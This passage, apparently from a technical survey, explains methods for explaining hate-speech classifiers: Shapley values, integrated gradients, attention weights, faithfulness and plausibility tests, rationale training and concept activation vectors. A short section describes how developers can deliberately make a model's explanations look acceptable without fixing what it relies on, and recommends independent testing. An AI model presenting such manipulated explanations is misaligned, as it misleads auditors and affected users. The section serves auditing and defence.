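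The uniqueness result applies only after someone has defined f for posts with missing words. The definition could average the score over random replacements or over replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. In hateful training data, the most likely word between "calling" and "disgusting" is often another group name, so with replacements that fit, removing "immigrants" would barely lower the score and the word would get much less credit. Sarpong and Commey cite work that distinguishes four "Shapley values" for explaining models and shows that they disagree even on simple examples, so a report that gives Shapley values is incomplete unless it names the version.

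Calculating the values exactly takes 2^M runs of the classifier. That is 128 for all seven words of the running post and over a billion for a post of thirty words. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP software therefore estimates them. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but forces it to match the scores of the empty and the full post. It weights the versions in between by

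(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where k is the number of words kept and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. This weighting favours versions that keep almost all or almost none of the words, whereas LIME favours only those close to the full post. With LIME's own weighting, the fit does not in general produce Shapley values.

An extension called the Shapley–Taylor index also gives values to pairs of words. Applied to the eight scores, it assigns 0.10 to "immigrants" alone, 0.40 to "disgusting" alone, 0 to "stop" alone, and 0.387 to "immigrants" and "disgusting" as a pair. Each pair that includes "stop" gets −0.013. This describes the classifier better than the single-word lists do, because it separates the mention of immigrants from the combination that causes the removal. However, the list of values can be long, since a thirty-word post has 435 pairs.

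### Integrated gradients

The methods so far use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Someone with access to the network can instead calculate its gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each number in a word's vector changes. The gradient at the post itself can mislead, because the score flattens as it nears 1. As the gap between the hate and not-hate totals grows, the score rises at a rate of score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.50 but 0.08 at 0.91. An insult could therefore have a small gradient even if it caused most of the rise in the score.

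Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by measuring the gradient along the way. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a *baseline* input that stands for the absence of content and moves in a straight line to the vectors of the actual post. For each number xᵢ in those vectors, with baseline value bᵢ,

attribution = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + a(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ da.

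F is the score, and a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the post. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points, then sums the results over all the numbers in a word's vector. The attributions add up to the post's score minus the baseline's score, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that they do.

For text they use a baseline of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual sentence. They argue that this is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, close to zero. If that baseline scored 0.30 (an invented figure), there would be only 0.61 to distribute among the words, compared with 0.86 when the baseline is the blanked-out post. The table of eight scores isn't enough to calculate integrated gradients for the running post, because the method depends on points between the baseline and the post that no wording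 produces.

Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example in which integrated gradients and Shapley values differ although neither is wrong. A function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole result to the input of 1, since only that input limits the outcome, while Shapley values assign half to each. Suppose a classifier's score depended in this way on the weaker of two signals, one for a protected group and one for an insult. In a post with a weak group signal and a strong insult signal, integrated gradients would assign the whole score to the group name. A reader might take this for bias against the group, although Shapley values for the same classifier would split the score evenly between the two signals.

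### Attention weights

Many networks contain a component called attention, which decides how much each word's vector contributes to the next step. In the simplest design, the network computes a weight α for each word and forms the mixture

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …,

where each h is the vector at one word's position. The weights are positive and sum to 1. They cost nothing extra to compute, and they make attractive heatmaps, so researchers often presented them as the importance of each word.

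Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on recurrent networks, the usual design for text before BERT. They compared how attention ranked words with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out (occlusion). On tweets about drug side effects, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.29 for one class and 0.40 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings. On messages about hockey and baseball, it was at most 0.14. They also took a negative film review in which the network had put much of its attention on "waste", and found other attention weights that favoured "was" and gave almost the same score.

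A likely reason is that each h already contains information from neighbouring words, so the weight on one position reflects more than one word. When Jain and Wallace used a network that does not mix information from neighbouring words into each h, the correlations with gradients were much higher, mostly between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks.

Other researchers found some value in attention. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that it "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, retested Jain and Wallace's claims. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they found that fixed, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets. Attention could hardly explain much in those cases. They also had difficulty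 training networks to reach the same predictions with very different attention, which suggests that training would not readily produce the alternatives Jain and Wallace constructed.

Attention weights can't be negative, so they can't show that a word lowered the hate-speech score. Even if a classifier handled counter-speech perfectly, "stop" and "disgusting" might both have large weights, and a reader couldn't tell from them which word was the objection and which was the insult. The standard version of BERT also has twelve sets of attention weights in each of its twelve layers, and there is no agreed way to reduce these 144 sets to one number per word.

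### Cost, access and disagreement

The methods differ greatly in what they require. For a post of thirty words, the approximate demands are as follows.

| Method | Runs of the classifier | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31 | scores for submitted text |
| LIME | about 5,000 | scores for submitted text |
| Shapley values, exact | 1.07 billion | scores for submitted text |
| Kernel SHAP | a sample whose size the user chooses | scores for submitted text |
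| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a gradient | the network's internals |
| Attention weights | 1 | the network's internals |

An outside auditor with access to a scoring service could use the first two methods or Kernel SHAP, but the person who wrote the example post could use none of them because they never see a score.

Different methods often give different answers about the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5. In a moderation study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which they trained on 20,000 comments from news websites to recognise toxic language in general. SHAP concentrated on a few explicit words, usually insults, while integrated gradients spread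 the attribution across many words. In one harmless comment that the model classified correctly, the words with the highest values included "away", "war", "to" and "http".

Dhara and Sheth conclude that SHAP is easier to read while integrated gradients capture more context. Their evidence is thin because they give no measure of agreement between the methods, don't state which baseline they used, and print different comments as examples for the two methods. A diffuse attribution could reflect the classifier's real use of context or a poor baseline. The comparison does suggest that a platform's choice of method may determine whether a moderator sees one highlighted insult or a faintly coloured paragraph. Neither result is evidence of what the classifier relied on until someone tests it against the classifier.

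### Using attributions to change the classifier

Kennedy and colleagues used attributions to repair a classifier as well as to inspect it. Ordinary occlusion measures a word in one particular sentence. Their method, sampling and occlusion, also varies the neighbouring words, with a language model supplying the alternatives:

φ(word) = average over sampled contexts of [ gap with the word − gap with the word blanked out ],

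where the gap is the hate total minus the not-hate total. They averaged these values over the Gab test posts to find the words that raised the score most. The top twenty included slurs, but also "jews", "muslim", "mexican", "islam" and "mosques". "Nitrous" and "niro" were on the list too. They share their first letters with a racial slur, and since BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, the shared piece is the probable cause.

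The researchers then trained the classifier again with an extra penalty on the importance of 25 group names:

total penalty = classification penalty + α × Σ φ(group name)².

The penalty pushed the average effect of "muslim" toward zero during training. The network could still respond to the word when it appeared beside particular other words, because the penalty applies to the average over contexts. The table adds the results of this training to the earlier ones for Gab posts and *New York Times* articles. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

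| Training | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names removed from the text | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With the stronger penalty, the classifier made about as few mistakes on news articles as the one that never received the names, and it lost much less of its ability to find hate speech. The 1.6-point gain in F1 with the weaker penalty is less certain, because ordinary BERT's results varied by about 3 points between runs. The penalty on plain occlusion did worse on Gab, probably because it discourages any use of the name in a given sentence, including the combinations that make the sentence hateful.

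A network trained under such a penalty might learn to make its explanation look right while relying on something equivalent. The news articles provide a check that does not depend on the explanation, and errors on them fell. The word rankings are harder to interpret. "Muslim" dropped by 1,855 places, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned more general features of hate speech. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also entered the top twenty, and these have no obvious connection with hate. The penalty removed a fault that the researchers had named in advance, but it did not constrain what the classifier relied on instead.

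### Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency

A single attribution mixes how necessary a word is for the decision with how sufficient it is. Balkır and colleagues estimate the two separately. For necessity, they replace the word, sometimes along with others, and count how often the decision changes. For sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others, and count how often the classifier still labels the post hateful. A language model writes the replacements, which can be several words long. The researchers trained it only on harmless text. Otherwise, it might respond to "Muslims" by adding an insult, and the classifier's correct reaction to the insult would look like a reaction to "Muslims".

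They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using either "hate" or the broader category "abuse" as the label. For each classifier they calculated the average scores of "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful HateCheck sentences. They then measured how often the same classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about each group. The results for "Muslims" were as follows.

| Dataset and label | LIME | SHAP | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
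|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 2018, hate | 0.013 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Twitter 2018, abuse | 0.042 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Twitter 2017, hate | −0.002 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Twitter 2017, abuse | −0.032 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit 2021, hate | 0.042 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit 2021, abuse | 0.087 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 96% |

The two Twitter abuse classifiers have almost the same SHAP average, yet one flagged harmless sentences more than three times as often as the other. Their sufficiency scores clearly differ. SHAP would have warned an auditor reasonably well in the other four cases, but the LIME averages are all so close to zero that the auditor would probably have seen no problem.

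Low necessity predicted a different error, the flagging of insults aimed at objects, such as sentences about hating cauliflower. The 2018 abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups and flagged 37 percent of these insults. The Reddit classifier for hate had the highest scores, 0.96 and 0.97, and flagged none. The sample is small, with six classifiers and two groups, and Balkır and colleagues describe the machine-written replacements as mixed in quality. Still, it is unusual for explanations of one set of sentences to predict errors on another.

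In the running post, the eight scores show that "immigrants" is necessary for the removal but far from sufficient, since the score reaches only 0.15 without the insult. The fault is that "immigrants" and "disgusting" together are sufficient whether or not the writer objects. The Shapley value of 0.287 for "immigrants" might wrongly suggest that the fault is the mention of immigrants itself.

### What a list of words cannot express

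An attribution gives each word a single number, so it can't show how words relate to each other, as they do in negation. Suppose a better classifier gave "stop" a value of −0.60 in the running post. The score might fall because "stop" applies to "calling immigrants disgusting", or because the classifier lowers the score wherever "stop" appears, including in "Immigrants are disgusting and have to stop coming here". The highlighted words would look the same in both cases. Values for phrases help somewhat. The method that Kennedy and colleagues used can score "calling immigrants disgusting" and then the same phrase with "stop" in front, and a large drop between them would be evidence that the classifier handles the negation. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their work does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

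Preprocessing sometimes removes negation before the classifier receives the text. In *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods*, Nandini and Schmid (2023) applied LIME to a BERT classifier after deleting common function words from the tweets with a standard software library, whose English list of such words includes "not". The classifier then receives "immigrants are not disgusting" without the word that reverses its meaning, and LIME cannot assign that word a value. Nandini and Schmid deleted these words because performance was almost the same without them, which suggests that few of their test tweets depended on negation.

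The values assigned to individual words don't show how the classifier treats the writer's stance. In the running post, the value for "disgusting" is the same whether the classifier treats the insult as the writer's opinion or as a report. Irony makes this harder. One comment that Dhara and Sheth's classifier wrongly flagged mocks Hillary Clinton for looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". The writer applies the borrowed insult to people like himself. A highlight on "deplorable" could accurately reflect the classifier's decision without helping a moderator see why the flag was wrong.

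Sometimes no word in the list has a substantial value. Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021), in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, wrote two similar insults, one about Muslims and their god and the other about Black people and their slang. Their classifier gave the first a 75 percent probability of being racist, and the word "muslims" had a large Shapley value. It gave the second only 24 percent, and no word had a substantial value. The low values were consistent with the low probability, but they could not show what the classifier should have detected. A second classifier, which also used the user's past vocabulary and follower network, gave the insult about Black people 55 percent. Listing only the post's words would leave out part of what that classifier used.

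Implied meaning may not be found in any particular word or phrase. Kennedy and colleagues describe a Gab post that says Donald Trump was criticised for his vulgar insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was simply speaking the truth. The first sentence could come from a newspaper, and the second contains no insult and names no group. To recognise the contempt, a reader has to work out what "the truth" refers to and know who lives in those places.

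## Checking an explanation against the model and against human reasons

Highlighting a word in a post implies that the word affected the classifier's score. Researchers can test this by altering the post and checking whether the score changes as expected. This test measures faithfulness and requires only the classifier. They can also ask people which words they would have highlighted, which measures plausibility but doesn't show how the classifier works. Researchers often report both results as "explainability", so readers can easily mistake a good plausibility score for evidence of faithfulness.

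### Removing the words, then keeping only the words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two faithfulness tests that studies of hate-speech classifiers commonly use. Both apply to a *rationale*, the set of words given as the reason for a label. A person can mark one, or software can extract one from a model, for example by taking the words with the highest attributions. The tests are

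*comprehensiveness* = score of the whole post − score without the rationale's words,

*rationale sufficiency* = score of the whole post − score of the rationale's words alone.

If the classifier relied on these words, removing them should lower the score a lot, and keeping only them should barely lower it. A faithful rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency, despite what the second name suggests. (The sufficiency score that Balkır and colleagues give to a single word runs the other way.)

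The eight invented scores for the running post are enough to calculate both. "You have to" and "calling" stay in place throughout.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Rationale sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| immigrants, disgusting | 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86 | 0.91 − 0.93 = −0.02 |
| stop | 0.91 − 0.93 = −0.02 | 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86 |
| disgusting | 0.91 − 0.13 = 0.78 | 0.91 − 0.45 = 0.46 |

"Immigrants, disgusting" passes both tests. It is a faithful explanation, and it shows a bad reason for removing the post. Most people would point to "stop" if asked what kind of post this is, but it is a false explanation of this classifier's behavior. "Disgusting" alone does fairly well on the first test but badly on the second, because the score passes 0.80 only when "immigrants" appears with it.

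A rationale can also score well just by being long. If the rationale were the whole post, it would have a sufficiency of exactly 0 and the highest comprehensiveness, but it wouldn't show which words mattered. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control for length, either by setting the rationale's length to the average number of words that people marked in the same dataset or by averaging the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

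Removing any words can change the score by damaging the text, so DeYoung and colleagues also tested rationales made of random words. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only random words lowered the score by 0.487 on average, compared with 0.389 for LIME's words and 0.583 for the words with the most attention. A smaller drop is better on this sufficiency test, so attention did worse than chance. On comprehensiveness, where a larger drop after removing the words is better, attention scored 0.105, only slightly above the 0.081 for random words, while LIME scored 0.437. Without the random figures, 0.105 might have looked like evidence that the model relied on the high-attention words. Neither test has an agreed pass mark, and DeYoung and colleagues describe how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

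### Comparing an explanation with the words people mark

Plausibility scores measure the overlap between a model's rationale and the words that people marked. Suppose annotators marked "immigrants", "disgusting" and "leave" in the invented post "Immigrants are disgusting and should leave", and the model's rationale is "immigrants, disgusting". *Intersection over union*, or IoU, divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either, which gives 2/3, or 0.67. *Token F1* combines precision, the share of the model's words that people also marked (2 of 2), with recall, the share of the marked words that the model's rationale contains (2 of 3):

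token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80.

*IoU-F1* is coarser. It counts a rationale as a match if its IoU is above 0.5, then computes F1 from the matches across the test set. If each post has one human rationale and one model rationale, the score is the share of posts that match.

Suppose someone marks "stop" as the reason the post in our running example is harmless. The faithful rationale, "immigrants, disgusting", then has an overlap of 0 with the human's reason, and the false rationale has an overlap of 1. Choosing the explanation with the higher overlap would therefore select the false one for this post.

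The best-known English collection of human rationales is *HateXplain* (2020), which Binny Mathew and colleagues built from 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words behind their decision only in hateful and offensive posts. If the running example were in this dataset and correctly labelled normal, nobody could calculate an overlap score for it, because the annotators would not have marked "stop" as the word that makes it harmless.

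The annotators also disagreed a good deal. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words, and *HateXplain* gives 0.46 for the labels. If two random labels would differ 65 percent of the time (an invented figure), an alpha of 0.42 means that two annotators differ about 38 percent of the time.

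One post in Muscato and colleagues' paper calls people who favour immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech, and the IoU of their marked words was 0.83. The third labelled it offensive and marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", which the other two had not. The third annotator's IoU with the others was only 0.56 and 0.44. Which words count as the reason depends on what the annotator thinks is wrong with the post. A majority vote over the words drops "idiot", so a model that highlighted it would score lower even though one of the three annotators marked it too.

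Average overlap between annotators across the dataset was apparently 0.35 (the Portuguese dataset is named twice in the sentence reporting it). A model's rationale needs an overlap of 0.5 to count as a match, so by that standard one annotator's rationale would often fail to match another's. The Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labeled each comment only as offensive or not, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words they marked.

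Annotators can also learn to agree. For *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark words in 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. Agreement was between 61 and 80 percent in the early rounds. After more guidance sessions and another round of marking, it reached a kappa of 0.81 to 0.85, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The extra training may have removed careless mistakes or taught annotators to give the project's reasons instead of their own.

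### Equal accuracy, unequal overlap

Two of the English models that Muscato and colleagues compare suggest that overlap with human rationales is a poor guide to which classifier makes better decisions. One classified 69.8 percent of posts correctly and the other 69.6 percent, but their overlap scores (IoU-F1) were 0.120 and 0.539. Their comprehensiveness scores were also close, at 0.424 and 0.417. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) had already reported identical figures for the same two models, so the second publication does not confirm the first.

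Across all ten English models in Muscato and colleagues' main table, the correlation between IoU-F1 and comprehensiveness works out at about −0.1, so knowing how closely a model's highlights match people's would not help predict how much its score depends on the highlighted words.

Different versions of the same faithfulness test may not agree either. The "soft" versions scale each word's vector according to its attention instead of removing the word. The ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. For sufficiency, the correlations were negative, −0.46 and −0.21, so models that did well on one version tended to do worse on the other. These estimates are weak because, with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to differ significantly from zero.

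Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were negatively correlated with each other, at −0.52 and −0.74. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, although Muscato and colleagues describe the relationship as a trade-off.

### What training on human reasons achieves

Both models in the first comparison had learned from human rationales as well as labels. The hope behind such training is that a classifier taught where people look will come to decide for the reasons people have. In the method of Eilertsen and colleagues, supervised rational attention (SRA), training minimises

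total penalty = classification penalty + λ × average of (attention − mark)².

"Attention" is each word's share of the attention. "Mark" is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave reasons chose the word, and 0 otherwise. The extra term applies only to hateful and offensive posts, and to only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights. As λ rose from 0 to 100, IoU-F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the classifier's own F1 barely changed.

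The network may already have relied on the right words, and training may have made one set of weights show them. Or the network may have learned to show them there while the other 143 sets worked as before. The faithfulness tests give some evidence about which is true. All the figures below come from Eilertsen and colleagues. BERTimbau is a Portuguese version of BERT that they also used for the Portuguese SRA model.

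| Classifier and source of the rationale | IoU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Rationale sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, earlier rationale-trained BERT, attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| English, the same BERT, LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| English, SRA, attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Portuguese, BERTimbau, LIME | 0.586 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| Portuguese, BERTimbau, SHAP | 0.660 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
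| Portuguese, SRA, attention | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

In English, SRA's highlights resemble human ones far more closely than the earlier model's do, but removing them lowers the classifier's score no more than removing the earlier model's. In Portuguese, SRA's highlights are the most human-like of all, but removing them lowers the score only about half as much as removing LIME's words does for ordinary BERTimbau. That comparison is rough because the classifiers differ as well as the explanations. Sufficiency did improve, and Eilertsen and colleagues attribute the negative figures to the model being "less distracted by the context" when it receives only the highlighted words. This would be a fault with counter-speech, because the context makes the post harmless.

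A classifier's behaviour on posts that name groups is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on any explanation. One measure is roughly the chance that the classifier scores a toxic post that names no group above a normal post that names one. It was 0.709 for BERT without rationale training, 0.745 for the earlier rationale-trained model and 0.718 for SRA. The earlier model made fewer errors of the kind in the running example, although its attention matched people's marks no better than BERT's did (0.120 against 0.130). SRA improved much less, even though its highlights matched people's marks far better.

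SRA did better than both at giving hateful posts that name a group higher scores than normal posts that don't. It may just give higher scores than the earlier model to any post that names a group, which could be because annotators often mark the group's name as part of the reason.

Two of Eilertsen and colleagues' own examples also raise doubts. For "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", SRA put 84 percent of its attention on "hate" and "all". The annotators had marked those words, but the hostile part is surely "go back to where you came from". A simple keyword filter would also pick out "hate". In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, SRA put 99 percent of its attention on the slur and correctly classified the post as harmless. If attention showed the reason for a verdict, SRA would have classified the post as harmless because of the slur.

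Disputed labels make the accuracy figures uncertain too. Eilertsen and colleagues removed 335 test posts, about one in six, because their labels seemed doubtful, and SRA's F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. They found these posts by analysing the model's predictions, so F1 would probably have risen somewhat even if the labels were correct. They acknowledge that some of the apparent errors may be legitimate disagreements.

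The overlap score may be easier to raise than it appears. Muscato and colleagues trained one SRA variant with "randomly sampled" words in place of those marked by the majority of annotators, and its IoU-F1 was 0.557, slightly above the original SRA's 0.539. The description does not specify whether the words were sampled from the whole post or only from those that some annotator had marked. If they came from the whole post, an overlap of 0.539 would be weak evidence that a model had learned anything from human reasons. In Portuguese, the random variant scored much lower than the original, 0.373 against 0.716.

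Rehman and colleagues provide the best evidence that rationale training can improve a classifier's reasons. They trained two multilingual networks in each of three languages, with and without human rationales, and explained all of them with LIME. LIME does not use the attention weights that the training had adjusted, so better results are less likely to reflect only a change in those weights. In all six comparisons, the rationale-trained network had higher accuracy, token F1 and comprehensiveness, and lower sufficiency. In English, for example, one network's comprehensiveness rose from 0.650 to 0.745 and its sufficiency fell from 0.124 to 0.056.

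Some of these gains are very small, and Rehman and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. They also measured faithfulness on the top five tokens. If these tokens are whole words, they cover most of an average Telugu comment, which is 6.46 words long, so almost any five would score well.

Their full system's explanations are less convincing. The system trains the network further on rationales from its own explanation method, which compares the score of the full post with the scores of single words, pairs and triples. It then adds words chosen by Llama-3.1, a separate language model, to the final explanation. Those words can make the explanation more plausible, but nothing shows that they influenced the classifier's decision. On Hindi posts, Llama-3.1 had the highest IoU-F1 of any system tested, 0.306, but got only 52 percent of the labels right.

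Rationale training reliably makes highlights look better when it acts directly on them, and it may also improve the classifier somewhat. But this training is unlikely to teach a classifier to recognise counter-speech when harmless posts have no marked words. Researchers could test this directly by running the classifier on HateCheck's counter-speech sentences before and after the training.

### The dispute over attention

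Rationale training with attention relies on the assumption that attention can serve as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's experiments with alternative attention weights gave evidence against this, but Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

The results of DeYoung and colleagues partly support each side. On film reviews, attention was better than LIME at ranking the words people had marked above the others (0.417 against 0.280). Removing LIME's words lowered the model's score more than removing attention's (0.187 against 0.129), but removing attention's words still lowered it more than removing random ones (0.058). On these reviews, attention carried some information about what the model used, but it made the model look more human than it was. On the sentence-pair task, attention barely beat random words on comprehensiveness (how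 much the score falls when the words are removed) and did worse than random words on sufficiency (how well the words alone preserve the score), so it was a poor guide to what the model used.

Another reply is to change the model's design. In a *hard selection* model, one network selects words from the post and a second decides from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction, because the second network has no other input. But they show only which words the second network received, not why the first network, which reads the whole post, selected them. If the first network passed on "immigrants" and "disgusting" from the running post and left out "stop", the explanation would be accurate, but the second network would decide without the word that conveyed the writer's objection.

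### Disagreement between methods, and two proofs

Earlier comparisons of SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients found that attribution methods often disagree. One response is that the methods measure different things, so two different rankings can both be correct. Another is to choose between methods by their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. This is reasonable, but it favors LIME, because both the tests and LIME work by removing words. LIME's good results partly reflect this similarity.

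Some disagreement is unavoidable when features occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. If group names and insults nearly always appear together in the training data, one version of the classifier might rely more on "immigrants" and a retrained version more on "disgusting". A ranking that stays the same across versions would be unfaithful to one of them, and a ranking that changes would be unstable. The only other option is to leave the two words unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The usual reply is to average over many trained models, which helps a researcher studying a kind of classifier. But the writer of the running post is asking about the particular version that removed it, and an average over versions would not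 answer her question.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to a single fixed model when the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Suppose a user wants to infer from the attributions how the output responds to changes in one input near the example. For sufficiently rich classes of model, including ordinary neural networks, no rule for doing this is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

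For example, suppose a model's only input is the strength of an insult, and its score is 0.05 at the baseline and 0.91 for the post. By completeness, the attribution is 0.86, whether making the insult slightly stronger would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. An attribution of zero would mean only that the post and the baseline have the same score, and small changes to the post could still have large effects on it.

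The theorem is a worst-case result over a whole class of models, so it does not show that SHAP is always useless. Someone who knows more about the model can do better. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and a gradient answers questions about very small changes. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. The result therefore doesn't directly cover the simplest question about a word, whether it is present or blanked out, because that input has only two values.

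They also found failures on eight standard datasets, but these contained tables and images, not text. In the classifiers that Balkır and colleagues studied, SHAP would have given a useful warning about group names in most cases. Still, an engineer can't tell from the Shapley value of 0.287 for "immigrants" in the running post that blanking out the word lowers the score by 0.48. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. An engineer who wants to know whether "stop" affects the removal should score the post with and without it.

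### Explanations made to mislead

The problems so far can arise even when everyone is honest, but researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately make a model's explanations look acceptable without correcting what the model relies on. DeYoung and colleagues cite work that did this with attention weights. Such manipulation matters most when the company that removed the post also supplies the explanation and has an interest in how it looks.

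This kind of manipulation requires control over the model or the explanation software, and it is harder to hide from someone who tests the classifier's decisions directly. An auditor should therefore independently choose test sentences in ordinary wording and run them on the classifier the platform actually uses. Checking that an explanation agrees with human reasons does not protect against manipulation, because a misleading explanation would be designed to agree with them.

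### Accepting or rejecting an explanation

Someone who has an explanation and can run the classifier could check it as follows.

1. Write down what the explanation claims about this post and this version of the classifier. For the running post, the claim might be that "immigrants" and "disgusting" together produce the removal, whether or not the writer objects.
2. Score the post without the highlighted words, and then with only those words. Repeat this with a different way of replacing words, and with random sets of the same size. Reject the explanation if its words do no better than the random ones.
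3. Try leaving out each highlighted word in turn. If a shorter list does just as well, the longer one contains padding.
4. Use the explanation to predict the scores of new sentences before running them. The claim above predicts a high score for "Nobody should call immigrants disgusting" and a low one for "Nobody should call immigrants lazy". The second prediction is likely to fail, because the classifier may treat other insults in the same way, and the claim would then need widening from one word to a class of words.
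5. Compare the explanation with the rule only after it has passed these tests. If it is faithful but gives a reason that the rule does not allow, keep the explanation and reject the decision.

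## Testing whether the network relies on a concept the auditor names

Attributions identify words, but a rule against hate speech consists of concepts. An engineer with access to the network's internals can test for a concept directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the usual method, testing with concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They developed it for images, and their standard example is testing whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. The auditor defines the concept by collecting examples of it, and can do this after the network is trained, without retraining it.

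### From examples to a direction

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the classifier relies on the concept "describes a protected group in words of disgust or anger".

1. Collect sentences that show the concept, such as "Immigrants are vile", and a set of random sentences.
2. Run all of them through the network and record their vectors at one layer. For a BERT classifier this is usually the final vector of the marker in front of the post.
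3. Fit a linear separator, a flat boundary with the concept sentences on one side and the random ones on the other.
4. Take the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it that points toward the concept sentences. This is the *concept activation vector*, v.
5. Take a set of posts, move each one's vector r a tiny distance along v, and measure how fast the hate total h changes.

The result of the last step is the post's sensitivity to the concept:

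S = limit of [h(r + εv) − h(r)] / ε as ε shrinks to 0 = (gradient of h at r) · v.

The method uses the hate total because the score flattens near 1. The dot means multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results. In an invented example, a gradient of (0.4, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, so a small step toward the concept raises the hate total.

Two formulas summarise the sensitivities of many posts:

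share = number of posts with S > 0 / number of posts,

size = sum of the positive sensitivities / number of posts.

If four more posts have sensitivities of 0.30, −0.05, 0.12 and 0.10, the share is 4/5 = 0.8 and the size is 0.60/5 = 0.12. Halving every sensitivity would halve the size and leave the share at 0.8. An earlier version of the size, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), keeps the negative values and would give 0.11 for the original sensitivities.

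The share can be nearly useless when it is computed at the marker's final vector. In the design Kennedy and colleagues used, the hate total is a weighted sum of this vector's numbers, so the gradient is identical for every post and the share has to be 0 or 1. RoBERTa classifiers usually have one more layer after this vector, which lets the sensitivities vary between posts. An engineer can also test an earlier layer.

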